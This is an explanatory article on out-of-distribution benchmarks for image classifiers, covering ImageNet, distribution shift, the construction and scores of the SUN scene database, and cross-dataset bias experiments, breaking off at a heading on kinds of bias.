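# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation in vision, from the SUN scene database to ImageNet-C and its successors

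## What it means to test a vision model outside its training distribution

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "violin". Engineers train the model on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the model's ability to keep giving the right label when pictures differ systematically from its training pictures, such as photographs taken in fog, or drawings when the training set contained photographs. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test images with an agreed scoring method.

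Many of these benchmarks build on ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs that crowdworkers sorted under nouns from the WordNet dictionary. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that turned 1,000 of its classes into a standard test from 2010 onwards. Since 2012 the training set has held 1,281,167 images. The validation set has another 50,000, fifty for each class, and the contest's test set has 100,000 more, whose labels the organisers withheld. Researchers often use the validation set as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments.

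Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-ranked label is correct, and top-1 error is the share for which it is wrong. The contest used a more lenient score, top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the model's five highest-ranked labels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

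Most of the progress came from convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture and stack many layers of them. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and the later ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into patches, treat them as a sequence, and apply self-attention, which updates the representation of each patch using all the others. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) credits the design to Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

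### What an ordinary test set measures

A model's training distribution is the population of images, with their frequencies, from which its training data came. For a model trained on ImageNet, this is roughly the images that search engines returned for 1,000 nouns in several languages and that crowdworkers then accepted. We can define this population only by the procedure that produced it, which Russakovsky and colleagues also used for the validation images. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training data, because every test image is another draw from the same population.

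*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses ordinary accuracy as the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the classifier and (x, y) is an image and its label drawn from the training distribution. A high value means the classifier should perform well on average on future images from that distribution, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on any other images.

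Models that use very different rules can get the same score on an i.i.d. test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the object's position and nothing useful about its outline. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no amount of i.i.d. testing could have told them apart. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the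 example shows that i.i.d. tests can miss shortcuts but doesn't show how often they do.

The same thing happens with real photographs. If most cows in a training set stand on grass, grass becomes a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. A network that relies on it may label cows on grass correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

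Models that score almost the same on ordinary test images can differ much more on altered ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On the validation set, the mean top-1 accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A bigger network trained on far more data did better on average, but over thirty runs its accuracy varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with about 0.09 points on the validation set.

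Within each group of models, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images. This finding is limited because the models in each group score within a few tenths of a point of one another on ordinary images, leaving very little variation to correlate with anything. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the two accuracies often rise together across models of widely different strength, although some corruptions break the pattern. Ordinary accuracy can therefore help rank a weak model below a strong one, but it cannot by itself predict how far accuracy will fall on other images or separate models with similar scores. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that validation on in-distribution data is not a reliable way to choose a model for use outside that distribution.

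### Changed images and new classes

A test image is out of distribution (OOD) for a model if it differs systematically from that model's training distribution. It can differ in two quite separate ways, and the notation of probability helps to keep them apart. Write X for the image and Y for its label. The probability of a pair then splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each image turns up, and P(Y|X) describes which label goes with a particular image. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable). Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, state it as two conditions:

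P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), and P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x)

The distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Foggy photographs may be rare in the training set and make up the whole test set, but the correct label for a photograph of a dog in fog is still "dog". The assumption that labels stay fixed is somewhat idealised. If the fog is thick enough to hide the animal, the pixels no longer determine the label, and strictly speaking P(Y|X) has changed too. This happens in practice, since Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does.

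The test images may instead show classes that never occurred in training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this semantic shift and define it as a shift in which the training and test labels do not overlap. P(Y) changes because labels that had probability zero in training now appear, and P(X) changes with it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes. Familiar objects at night differ from the training data along one axis, a bicycle differs along the other if the classifier has never had a bicycle class, and a bicycle at night can differ along both.

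A new class can be hard to distinguish from an unusual example of a known class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". A cat could count as a new class, but if the model has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is an unusual example of a known class. The answer depends on how one interprets the labels, and the training data may not settle that.

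Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation requires a model to correctly label unfamiliar images of known classes, while OOD detection requires it to recognise that an image belongs to none of them. A standard classifier can't reject an image, so it assigns one of its 1,000 labels to everything it receives. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the examples of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie, and a self-driving car, which should hand control back to the driver when it meets an unknown kind of object. They observe that researchers mostly test generalisation with covariate shift, where the images change but the classes don't, and detection with semantic shift, where the classes are new.

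A detector usually uses a classifier that has already been trained. It computes a score s(x) for each image x and flags the image as out of distribution if s(x) falls below a threshold τ. Otherwise, the image keeps the classifier's label. The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label.

The two goals can conflict. A detector that flags every foggy photograph is responding to a real difference, but it also rejects photographs of dogs that the classifier might have labelled correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) therefore requires a system to label known classes correctly under changed conditions and to flag new classes. Other researchers have redefined the task as what Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call failure detection, in which an image counts as out of distribution exactly when the classifier gets it wrong. Under that definition,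 the same photograph of a dog in fog can be in distribution for one model and out of distribution for another.

### Three ways to build a shifted test

The easiest way to make a test outside the training distribution is to alter existing images with a program, for example by adding artificial fog to a clear photograph of a whippet from the ImageNet validation set. The label stays the same, so nobody has to annotate the new image. The researcher also has clear and foggy versions of every picture, and can attribute any fall in accuracy to the fog. D'Amour and colleagues describe the general method as drawing an image x and its label y from the training distribution, then replacing x with T(x), where T is some transformation of the image. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, is a test of this kind. Computed fog only imitates real fog, however, so a model might cope with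 the imitation and fail in real weather, or the reverse.

A researcher can also leave the old photographs alone and collect new images of the same classes, such as a drawing of a whippet instead of a photograph with added fog. If a drawing of a dog counts as a dog, the correct label is unchanged, so this is also covariate shift. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain images of this kind, while ObjectNet varies the settings and configurations of everyday objects. Researchers call this a natural shift, even when the images are drawings, because the difference comes from the choice of images rather than from altering old ones. New images need new labels, which cost money and introduce mistakes. The images also tend to differ from the old ones in several ways at once. A pencil drawing lacks the colour of a photograph, the texture of fur and usually the background, so if accuracy falls, the score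 alone does not show which of these caused the drop.

The remaining option is to borrow a dataset built for another purpose, such as SUN, a database of scene photographs that dates from 2010. If the dataset shares some classes with the training set, researchers can test whether the model labels those correctly. If it shares none, every label the model can give a photograph of a kitchen is wrong, "whippet" included, and researchers test instead whether the model can detect that the image belongs to none of its training classes.

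Borrowing an existing dataset saves labour but gives the researcher little control over what is in the pictures. To find cluttered photographs for a related object-detection contest, Russakovsky and colleagues searched Flickr for words such as "kitchenette" because the results were likely to show several of their target objects. A kitchen scene that counts as a new class may therefore contain many objects from the training classes, and a classifier that names an appliance on the counter has not obviously made a mistake. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also note that SUN and similar collections come from narrow domains. The images in these collections differ from ImageNet's in style as well as class, so a detector may respond to the style alone.

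### The same images, different models

Whether any of these pictures is out of distribution depends on the model as much as on the picture. This mattered little in practice while most of the models under test had been trained on ImageNet. It became important with models trained on image and caption pairs from the web, such as CLIP, the best known. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million such pairs and trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training moves an image's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

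A model of this kind can label images without training on the benchmark's examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The researcher puts each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of a whippet", and the model picks the phrase whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy by using a phrase instead of the class name alone, and another 3.5 by combining eighty different phrases.

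The other common way to use such a model is to freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its features. The accuracy of this classifier, called a linear probe, measures how good the features are. A probe trained on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there to 85.4%. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports 86.6% for DINOv2, which learned its features without human labels. However, a probed model has been fitted to the benchmark's training images and a zero-shot model has not, so their results on ImageNet are not equivalent tests of generalisation, even when the underlying network is identical.

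The foggy whippet is out of distribution for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, but it may well not be for a model trained on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures that resembled the noise, blur, weather and digital defects in ImageNet-C. Because a distribution depends on how often such pictures occur, and not only on whether they do, they also computed a standard distance between sets of images, for which lower means more alike. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for a set of distortions that they had designed to be outlandish. The drawing of the whippet may well not be out of distribution for a web-trained model either, since earlier work that they cite found that test sets defined by artistic style also overlap with LAION-400M.

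A web-trained model that scores well on foggy dogs may generalise well, or it may have seen many foggy pictures in training. Size alone has not removed the underlying difficulty. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that take both pictures and text, reports that every model it covered scored well below its ordinary level on one of the benchmark's out-of-distribution sets. The kitchen was a new class only because ImageNet's list of labels did not include it. With a zero-shot model, the researcher can add "a photo of a kitchen" to the list, which turns the detection test into ordinary classification.

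## The SUN database and what scene recognition measures, from 2010

Scene recognition means naming the kind of place a photograph shows, such as a kitchen or a beach, rather than an object in it. Before 2010, the largest dataset for this task had only 15 classes, assembled by several research groups over the previous decade. The classes were broad and easy to tell apart ("office", "city", "forest"), and the best published method already labelled 81.4% of the pictures correctly. In *SUN database*, Xiao, Hays and colleagues (2010) objected that 15 classes miss most of the variety in the places people encounter, and they built a replacement with 899 categories.

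SUN stands for "Scene UNderstanding". In its own test, the training and test photographs come from the same source. Researchers later used the collection to test models outside their training distribution, and those results depend on what its builders included and discarded.

### Building the database

Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) describe the construction in detail in *SUN Database*, along with an enlarged version with 908 categories and 131,072 images. The categories came from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplied ImageNet's nouns. The researchers took about 70,000 of its words for concrete things and picked by hand the nouns that could complete the phrase "I am in a place" or "Let's go to the place". They left out named places such as the Grand Canyon, vehicles seen from outside, and words that call up no particular view, such as "territory". They kept skyscrapers and other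 buildings, which could also count as objects, because buildings are known to activate human brain areas that process scenes. They also added a few places that WordNet lacked, such as "jewelry store".

This gave about 2,500 scene words. The team merged synonyms and split words such as "church", whose inside and outside look different, which brought the list to 908 categories. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues estimated from a random 2% sample of the same 70,000 words that about 27,000 name objects.

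To check the list, seven people, two of them authors, wrote down every half hour what kind of place they were in. Over 284 hours they named 54 kinds of place, all on the list. This suggests that the list covers everyday places well, but the researchers note that such a diary would rarely include a cloister or a cornfield.

To collect photographs, the team entered each word and its synonyms into several web search engines and kept colour images of at least 200 by 200 pixels. They deleted duplicates, aerial views, wrongly rotated pictures, and pictures that were very blurry or noisy or had distorted colours or added text. Nine people, again including some of the authors, then removed every image that didn't fit the written definition of its category. For similar categories such as "abbey", "church" and "cathedral", the team wrote explicit rules to keep the definitions from overlapping.

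The cleaning made the labels more reliable but the pictures easier to classify. Blur, noise and distorted colour closely resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and a model can do well on SUN without being tested on severe cases of them. Xiao and colleagues also mention in the 2010 paper that they filtered out ambiguous scenes, so SUN has few pictures of places halfway between two categories.

The number of photographs in a category depends on how common the place is, how often people photograph it and post the result, and whether they label the picture with a word on the list. SUN has more living rooms than airplane cabins, partly because people who take photographs on a plane don't necessarily label them "airplane cabin". In the diaries, the time people spent in each place followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common place takes up about half as much time as the first, and the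 third about a third as much. The sizes of SUN's categories followed a quite different curve. A model trained on SUN therefore learns from the places that people post and label on the web, in proportions unlike those of daily life.

Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge a cultural bias. The categories are English words, all the experiments with people were in English, and some used only participants in the United States. A list drawn from another language might divide places differently, but the researchers leave that question open.

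### SUN397 and its relatives

The web searches found few distinct photographs for many categories, so the team ran its recognition experiments on the 397 categories with at least 100 unique photographs each. This subset is now known as SUN397, and scores on "SUN" in recent image classification papers are usually for this subset.

Other datasets share the SUN name but measure different things. SUN09 has labels for the objects in its pictures and became a test domain in the cross-dataset experiments that began in 2011. The SUN Attribute database, which *Linear Probes Can Guide* (2026) credits to Patterson and Hays in 2012, describes scenes by their attributes. SUN RGB-D pairs colour photographs with depth maps, which record how far each point is from the camera. *DeepSight* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 38.4% on 1,000 samples from a set called SUN-D, apparently the depth maps of SUN RGB-D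 alone. That figure isn't comparable with a score on SUN397, because depth maps contain no colour and the classes differ.

### How well people recognise 397 kinds of place

Xiao and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States to avoid confusion over vocabulary. Each worker saw a photograph and chose a label for it from a three-level menu. The first level offered "indoor", "outdoor natural" and "outdoor man-made", the second offered groups of categories such as "workplace", and the third listed the categories themselves, each with one sample photograph. The test used 20 photographs from every category, 7,940 in all.

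The workers chose the recorded label 58.6% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. A significant number scored zero, apparently because they weren't trying. The researchers looked separately at 13 workers who each completed at least 100 tasks and got the first step of the menu right more than 95% of the time. These 13 did just over half of all the tasks, and their accuracy was 68.5%. One of the people who built the database scored 70.6%.

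Workers mostly confused categories with similar meanings, such as abbeys with churches, bayous with rivers, and sandbars with beaches. The 13 reliable workers labelled baseball stadiums "baseball field" 92% of the time. This probably wasn't a failure of vision, since they had one sample photograph for each label and hadn't seen the written rules that separate the two. SUN397 accuracy therefore measures both the ability to recognise a place and knowledge of which of several plausible names the builders of the database chose for it.

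### How well programs did

In the SUN397 test, Xiao and colleagues trained each program on 50 labelled photographs per category and tested it on about 50 others per category, nearly 20,000 test photographs in total. They compared many features, which are fixed procedures for turning a picture into a list of numbers. For each feature they trained 397 support vector machines, classifiers that each learn a boundary between one category and all the others.

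The crudest feature, called "tiny images", shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and compares the colours directly. GIST, designed for scenes, measures the strength of edges in eight directions and at four scales, then averages these measurements within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. The resulting 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers describe the picture's rough layout. HOG2×2 counts edge directions in much smaller cells and groups neighbouring cells together, so it keeps more local detail.

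The researchers also combined all the features, weighting each in proportion to the fourth power of its accuracy, so a feature twice as accurate as another counted sixteen times as much. The following accuracies come from their 2014 paper.

| Feature | 15-scene dataset | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny images | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| GIST | 72.9% | 16.3% |
| Dense SIFT | 56.8% | 23.5% |
| HOG2×2 | 82.2% | 26.3% |
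| All features except Overfeat | 86.4% | 37.5% |
| Overfeat | 84.9% | 40.3% |
| All features | 87.3% | 42.7% |

The 15-scene dataset could no longer separate the stronger methods. HOG2×2 was only about five points behind the full combination there, but more than sixteen points behind on SUN397. Extra training images also helped more on SUN397, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the older set was levelling off. The best result they knew of on SUN397 was 47.2%, from Fisher vectors, a method that describes how an image's small patches differ from a statistical model of typical patches.

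Overfeat is the only feature in the table from a deep network. The researchers couldn't train such a network on so few pictures, so they took one that others had trained on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted their usual classifier to its output. This is close to what researchers now call a linear probe, although their classifier was more flexible. The network's features, learned from photographs of objects, described scenes slightly better than all the hand-designed features together. This is good evidence that the features transfer to a new task, but weaker evidence that they generalise to unfamiliar images, since the classifier was trained on 50 SUN photographs of every category.

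The low score of dense SIFT on the 15-scene dataset is an accidental example of distribution shift. This feature describes the edges around closely spaced points and sorts the descriptions into 300 typical patterns. Xiao and colleagues computed it from the colour channels and learned the patterns from SUN, which contains only colour photographs. Several classes in the 15-scene dataset are black and white, and Xiao and colleagues blame this for a score far below what earlier researchers had obtained there with the same type of feature. Results on SUN397 alone would not have revealed the problem, because dense SIFT beat GIST there by seven points.

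The number of classes explains only part of the difficulty. When Xiao and colleagues sorted the SUN397 photographs into 16 broad groups, the full combination of features reached 60.7%, far below its 87.3% on the 15 classes of the older dataset. A group such as "shops and restaurants" contains places that look very different, while "forest" and "office" are fairly uniform. Telling indoor from outdoor scenes was much easier, with the combination reaching 94.2% and even tiny images reaching 82.7%. Some of the remaining errors were on photographs that show both, such as a room with a view through its window.

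Programs also made stranger mistakes than people. In the 2010 experiments, where the best program reached 38% accuracy, a program labelled one skatepark as the interior of a van. In 2014 the researchers counted how many different labels were needed to cover 95% of the answers for a typical category. The count was three for people, including the correct label, and eleven for the best combination of features. Programs using the better features tended to make the same mistakes as people, though.

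In some categories, however, the programs beat the people, often on pairs with similar meanings, such as sandbar and beach or landfill and garbage dump. The researchers warn that human accuracy isn't necessarily an upper limit. A program with 50 labelled examples of each category can learn how SUN's builders told them apart, while a worker with one sample photograph has to guess.

### Typical and untypical photographs

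An accuracy figure treats every test photograph as an equally good example of its class, but psychologists have long found that people see some members of a category as better examples than others. Xiao and colleagues measured this for the 706 SUN categories that had at least 22 photographs. They told workers the task was to choose illustrations for a dictionary, showed them 20 random photographs from one category, and asked for the three best and three worst examples. 935 people completed 77,331 trials, and every photograph appeared at least 12 times.

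The score of each photograph is

typicality = (best votes − 0.9 × worst votes) / number of appearances

A photograph that appeared 12 times and received six "best" votes and one "worst" vote scores (6 − 0.9) / 12 = 0.425. A score near 1 means that workers nearly always chose the picture as one of the best examples, and a score near −1 that they nearly always chose it as one of the worst. The factor of 0.9 breaks ties, and other values between 0.5 and 0.999 give almost the same ranking.

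The researchers then divided the SUN397 test photographs into four groups by typicality. The program with all features correctly labelled about 50% of the photographs in the most typical group, but only 23% in the least typical. Its confidence also rose with typicality, especially on the photographs it labelled correctly.

All these photographs had gone through the same searches and cleaning, and the program had trained on others from the same source. No group was out of distribution in the sense of coming from somewhere new, but accuracy on one was less than half of accuracy on another. A second team could follow SUN's method, with the same classes and search engines, and still get a noticeably different score because its members preferred typical examples more or less strongly than SUN's team did. The gap was measured on programs from 2014 and may be smaller for modern networks.

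### Objects in scenes

Annotators also outlined and named individual objects in the pictures, and by 2014 they had outlined 326,582 objects of 5,650 kinds. The average annotated image contains 16.8 objects of about nine kinds. The number of objects ranges from one, in a picture of the sky, to 190, in a picture of a crowd at a mosque. One kitchen photograph contains 46 kinds of object.

Photographs in the ImageNet contest contain far fewer objects than SUN's. Xiao and colleagues give an average for ImageNet of 1.59 objects per image in one place and apparently 2.7 in another. ImageNet's objects are also larger. A rectangle drawn around an object covers, on average, about 36% of the picture in ImageNet and less than 9% in SUN, where a fork covers about 0.09%. These differences arise because ImageNet's builders searched for pictures of particular objects, while SUN's searched for pictures of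 places, which included whatever objects were there. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it.

When a model trained on ImageNet is tested on SUN, several things therefore change at once, even if the object is familiar. The object is smaller, has more neighbours, and is less likely to be what the photographer wanted to show. Xiao and colleagues think SUN's object statistics are probably closer to those of real surroundings. They also point out that progress in detecting large objects doesn't necessarily carry over to small ones, which make up most object categories.

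Objects can reveal the scene as well. In SUN's annotated photographs, every bathtub is in a bathroom, while walls appear in 330 scene categories and so reveal little. Every annotated barn has sky above it. The researchers note that this is a fact about the database, since a barn can be photographed without sky. A classifier trained on such pictures could come to rely on sky as a spurious cue.

However, counting objects is not enough to recognise a scene. The team searched for pairs of pictures with the most similar sets of objects. One pair was an indoor stage and the outside of a mosque, because both had large crowds. Another was a market and an archive, both full of boxes.

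### Places, and photographs that need more than one label

SUN397 has one scene label per photograph, but its builders questioned the assumption that a photograph shows only one kind of scene. For a separate experiment in 2010, they collected 104 photographs of outdoor, mostly urban views and traced every scene they could find, an average of four per photograph. In 2014 they cut 1,000 new photographs into overlapping crops and showed each crop on its own to three workers, who chose among 47 scene categories or answered "none of the above". Of the 26,626 crops in the resulting test, 12,145 counted as showing no clear scene.

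Places, the larger successor to SUN, has millions of photographs, enough to train a deep network on scenes from scratch instead of starting with one trained on ImageNet. Its categories still overlap. *Knowledge Guided Disambiguation for Large-Scale Scene Classification with Multi-Resolution CNNs* (2016) examines the mistakes of a strong network on the 401-category version, Places401. The network confused supermarkets, pet stores and toyshops, which look much alike from outside. "Downtown", "building" and "skyscraper" can all be correct for the same photograph, so a network may be marked wrong for a correct answer if the database lists a different one. The paper calls label ambiguity a crucial issue for large scene datasets and proposes letting a photograph have several labels.

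### How SUN came into tests of distribution shift

SUN397's own test is in-distribution, so researchers studied shift in several other ways. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained a model on other collections and tested it on SUN09. From 2021, they also used SUN's scenes to test OOD detection in ImageNet classifiers.

SUN397 has also become a regular part of the test suites for web-trained models such as CLIP. SUN's photographs came from web search engines, so these models have probably seen many similar ones and perhaps some of the same files. A zero-shot score on SUN397 therefore shows how widely a model can apply what it learned from the web, and is weak evidence of how well it generalises to unusual images. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) classes SUN397 with "generic objects and scenes" and puts ImageNet-Sketch in a separate group for ImageNet and robustness,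 which seems the right division.

### What recent models score

The original CLIP gets roughly 60% on SUN397 without any examples. *LE-GDA* (2026) gives between 58.9% and 62.6% for four versions of it, and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* gives 63.2% for one of the same four, ViT-B/32. Small differences like this can come from the phrases put around the class names. Later models do better. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) lists 68.5% for MetaCLIP and 70.0% for SigLIP, two successors trained on billions of images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 78.5% for its largest model, PE-core G, which was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs.

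Linear probes score higher still, because they learn from SUN's training photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) uses linear probes to compare the largest models. It introduces a network with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned from images without captions.

| Model | Trained with captions | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | yes | 63.2% | – |
| EVA-CLIP 18B | yes | 77.7% | 85.0% |
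| PE-core G | yes | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| DINOv2 | no | – | 78.9% |
| DINOv3 | no | – | 81.1% |

The models trained with captions have a clear advantage on SUN397. PE-core G leads DINOv3 by about four points there, but by only 1.5 on average over the twelve datasets in the comparison. One possible reason is that SUN's categories began as a list of words, and a model trained with captions learns which differences between places people have words for. Retraining a whole network on SUN397 does not guarantee a higher score, at least for a smaller model. *Task Matrices* (2025) reports 78.1% for a small version of DINOv3 after such retraining.

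All the probes in the table, and the best zero-shot models, now score well above the 68.5% that the reliable workers reached in 2010. This doesn't show that they recognise places better than people do. A probe learns SUN's naming rules from examples that the workers never had. Even a few examples make a large difference. In the *LE-GDA* experiments, a simple classifier fitted to 16 labelled photographs per category raised the accuracy of the strongest version of CLIP from 62.6% to 75.8%. The network stayed the same, so its features must already have contained much of the information that the zero-shot test didn't reveal.

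Even so, SUN397 isn't saturated. PE-core G and DINOv3 average 94.5% and 93.0% across twelve benchmarks, and both score lowest on SUN397. Scores on it also rise unusually little with more training data. In *GoldiCLIP*'s comparison, a SigLIP model trained on 30 million images scores 64.0% on SUN397, only six points below the one trained on 10 billion. On a test of car models, the same two score 22.0% and 90.8%. Perhaps even a small sample of the web contains plenty of common scenes such as kitchens and beaches. SUN's overlapping labels may also limit every model's score, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

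When current models are wrong, the recorded label is usually among their next few guesses, which fits the second explanation. The version of CLIP with 63.2% top-1 accuracy has the recorded label among its five best guesses 91.3% of the time. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) measures this more finely. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of labels instead of one, and the researcher adjusts the size of the sets until they contain the recorded label as often as required. For a large MetaCLIP model with 76.0% top-1 accuracy on SUN397, sets averaging 1.69 labels contained the recorded label 90% of the time, and sets averaging 2.70 labels contained it 95% of the time.

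When a model labels an abbey as a church, it may be unable to tell the two apart, or both labels may fit the photograph. The statistics are the same in either case. To separate the two cases, people would have to go through the test photographs again and record every label that fits, and nobody appears to have published such a study for SUN397.

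## Training on one dataset and testing on another, from 2011

Training a model on one dataset and testing it on another directly measures how well it handles photographs that a different group collected, which SUN397's own test can't do. Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that almost nobody in object recognition reported such a test, even though most datasets were meant to represent the same visual world.

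In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros ran two experiments. They first tested whether a program could identify which dataset a photograph came from, then measured how much worse a classifier did on other datasets than on the one it was trained on.

### Guessing where a photograph came from

Torralba and Efros called the first experiment "Name That Dataset!". They drew 1,000 images at random from the training portion of each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, SUN09 and Caltech101, a collection of images of 101 kinds of object, found through Google. They trained a support vector machine to name the source of an image, and tested it on 300 images from the test portion of each dataset. The best version of the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

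If the twelve datasets had been random samples of the same world, no classifier could have reliably named an image's source more than 8% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the builders had different aims. Some collected whole scenes and others single objects, and the classifier tended to confuse datasets within the same group. To remove this difference, the researchers cut out only the cars from five of the datasets and repeated the analysis. The classifier still named the source correctly 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe, a collection of cluttered scenes, small objects often hid part of the car.

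If a program can identify which dataset an image came from, the datasets differ in P(X), the distribution of images. This difference need not make a classifier less accurate. For example, two groups might compress their files differently, which could reveal the source of each image but leave every car recognisable. To find out whether the differences reduce accuracy, researchers have to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another.

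### Cars and people in six datasets

Torralba and Efros used six datasets that all labelled cars and people: SUN09, LabelMe, ImageNet, Caltech101, MSRC, and the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, an annual recognition contest. For each object and each dataset, they trained a classifier on 500 images that contained the object and 2,000 that didn't. They then tested it on each dataset, using 50 images with the object and 1,000 without it, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The classifier, a standard one for its time, described a picture by counting typical small patches in it. They also trained detectors, which find the rectangle around each object.

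The score is average precision. The classifier ranks the test images by its confidence that each contains a car. For each image that does contain one, the researcher calculates the share of images up to that point in the ranking that contain cars. Average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one roughly 5%, because only 50 of the 1,050 test images contain a car.

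| Training set | Cars: home | Cars: other five | Drop | People: home | People: other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% | 26.6 | 11.5 | 57% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% | 20.7 | 27.1 | −31% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% | 20.7 | 33.9 | −63% |
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% | 99.6 | 25.0 | 75% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% | 78.4 | 29.8 | 62% |
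| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |

For cars, average precision fell from 53.4% on the home dataset to 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros remark that a loss of this size would turn the winner of the PASCAL contest into one of its worst entries. They compute each drop as

percent drop = (home − others) / home

For SUN09 this gives (28.2 − 19.8) / 28.2 = 30%. For Caltech101 it gives (96.9 − 26.7) / 96.9 = 72%, though the paper reports 73%, presumably because of rounding.

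Although SUN09 has a far smaller drop than Caltech101, the classifier trained on it was worse at finding cars in other datasets (19.8%) than the one trained on Caltech101 (26.7%). On the four datasets foreign to both, the two classifiers averaged 20.6% and 31.5%. SUN09's drop is smaller partly because its score on its own data was so low. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech101 showed virtually no generalisation and that researchers should have retired it long before. The detection results support this much better than the classification results do. On the same four datasets, the car detector trained on Caltech101 averaged 22.6%, compared with 51.2% for the one trained on SUN09.

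The negative drops for people show another problem with the formula. The percent drop mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the other test sets, so easy test sets can hide a real loss. A classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other datasets. That average is high because people are very easy to find in Caltech101 and MSRC, where the classifier scored 76.7% and 61.0%. On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC it averaged only 10.6%, about half its ImageNet score.

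Comparing classifiers on the same test set avoids this problem because the difficulty stays fixed. On all six test sets for people, the classifier trained on the same dataset beat the average of the five trained on other datasets. For cars in SUN09, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2%, while the others averaged 10.6%, which is 62% lower. For cars in Caltech101, the others averaged 59% lower. By this measure, the two datasets are about equally hard for a classifier trained on other data, although they looked very different by the first measure.

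### Four kinds of bias

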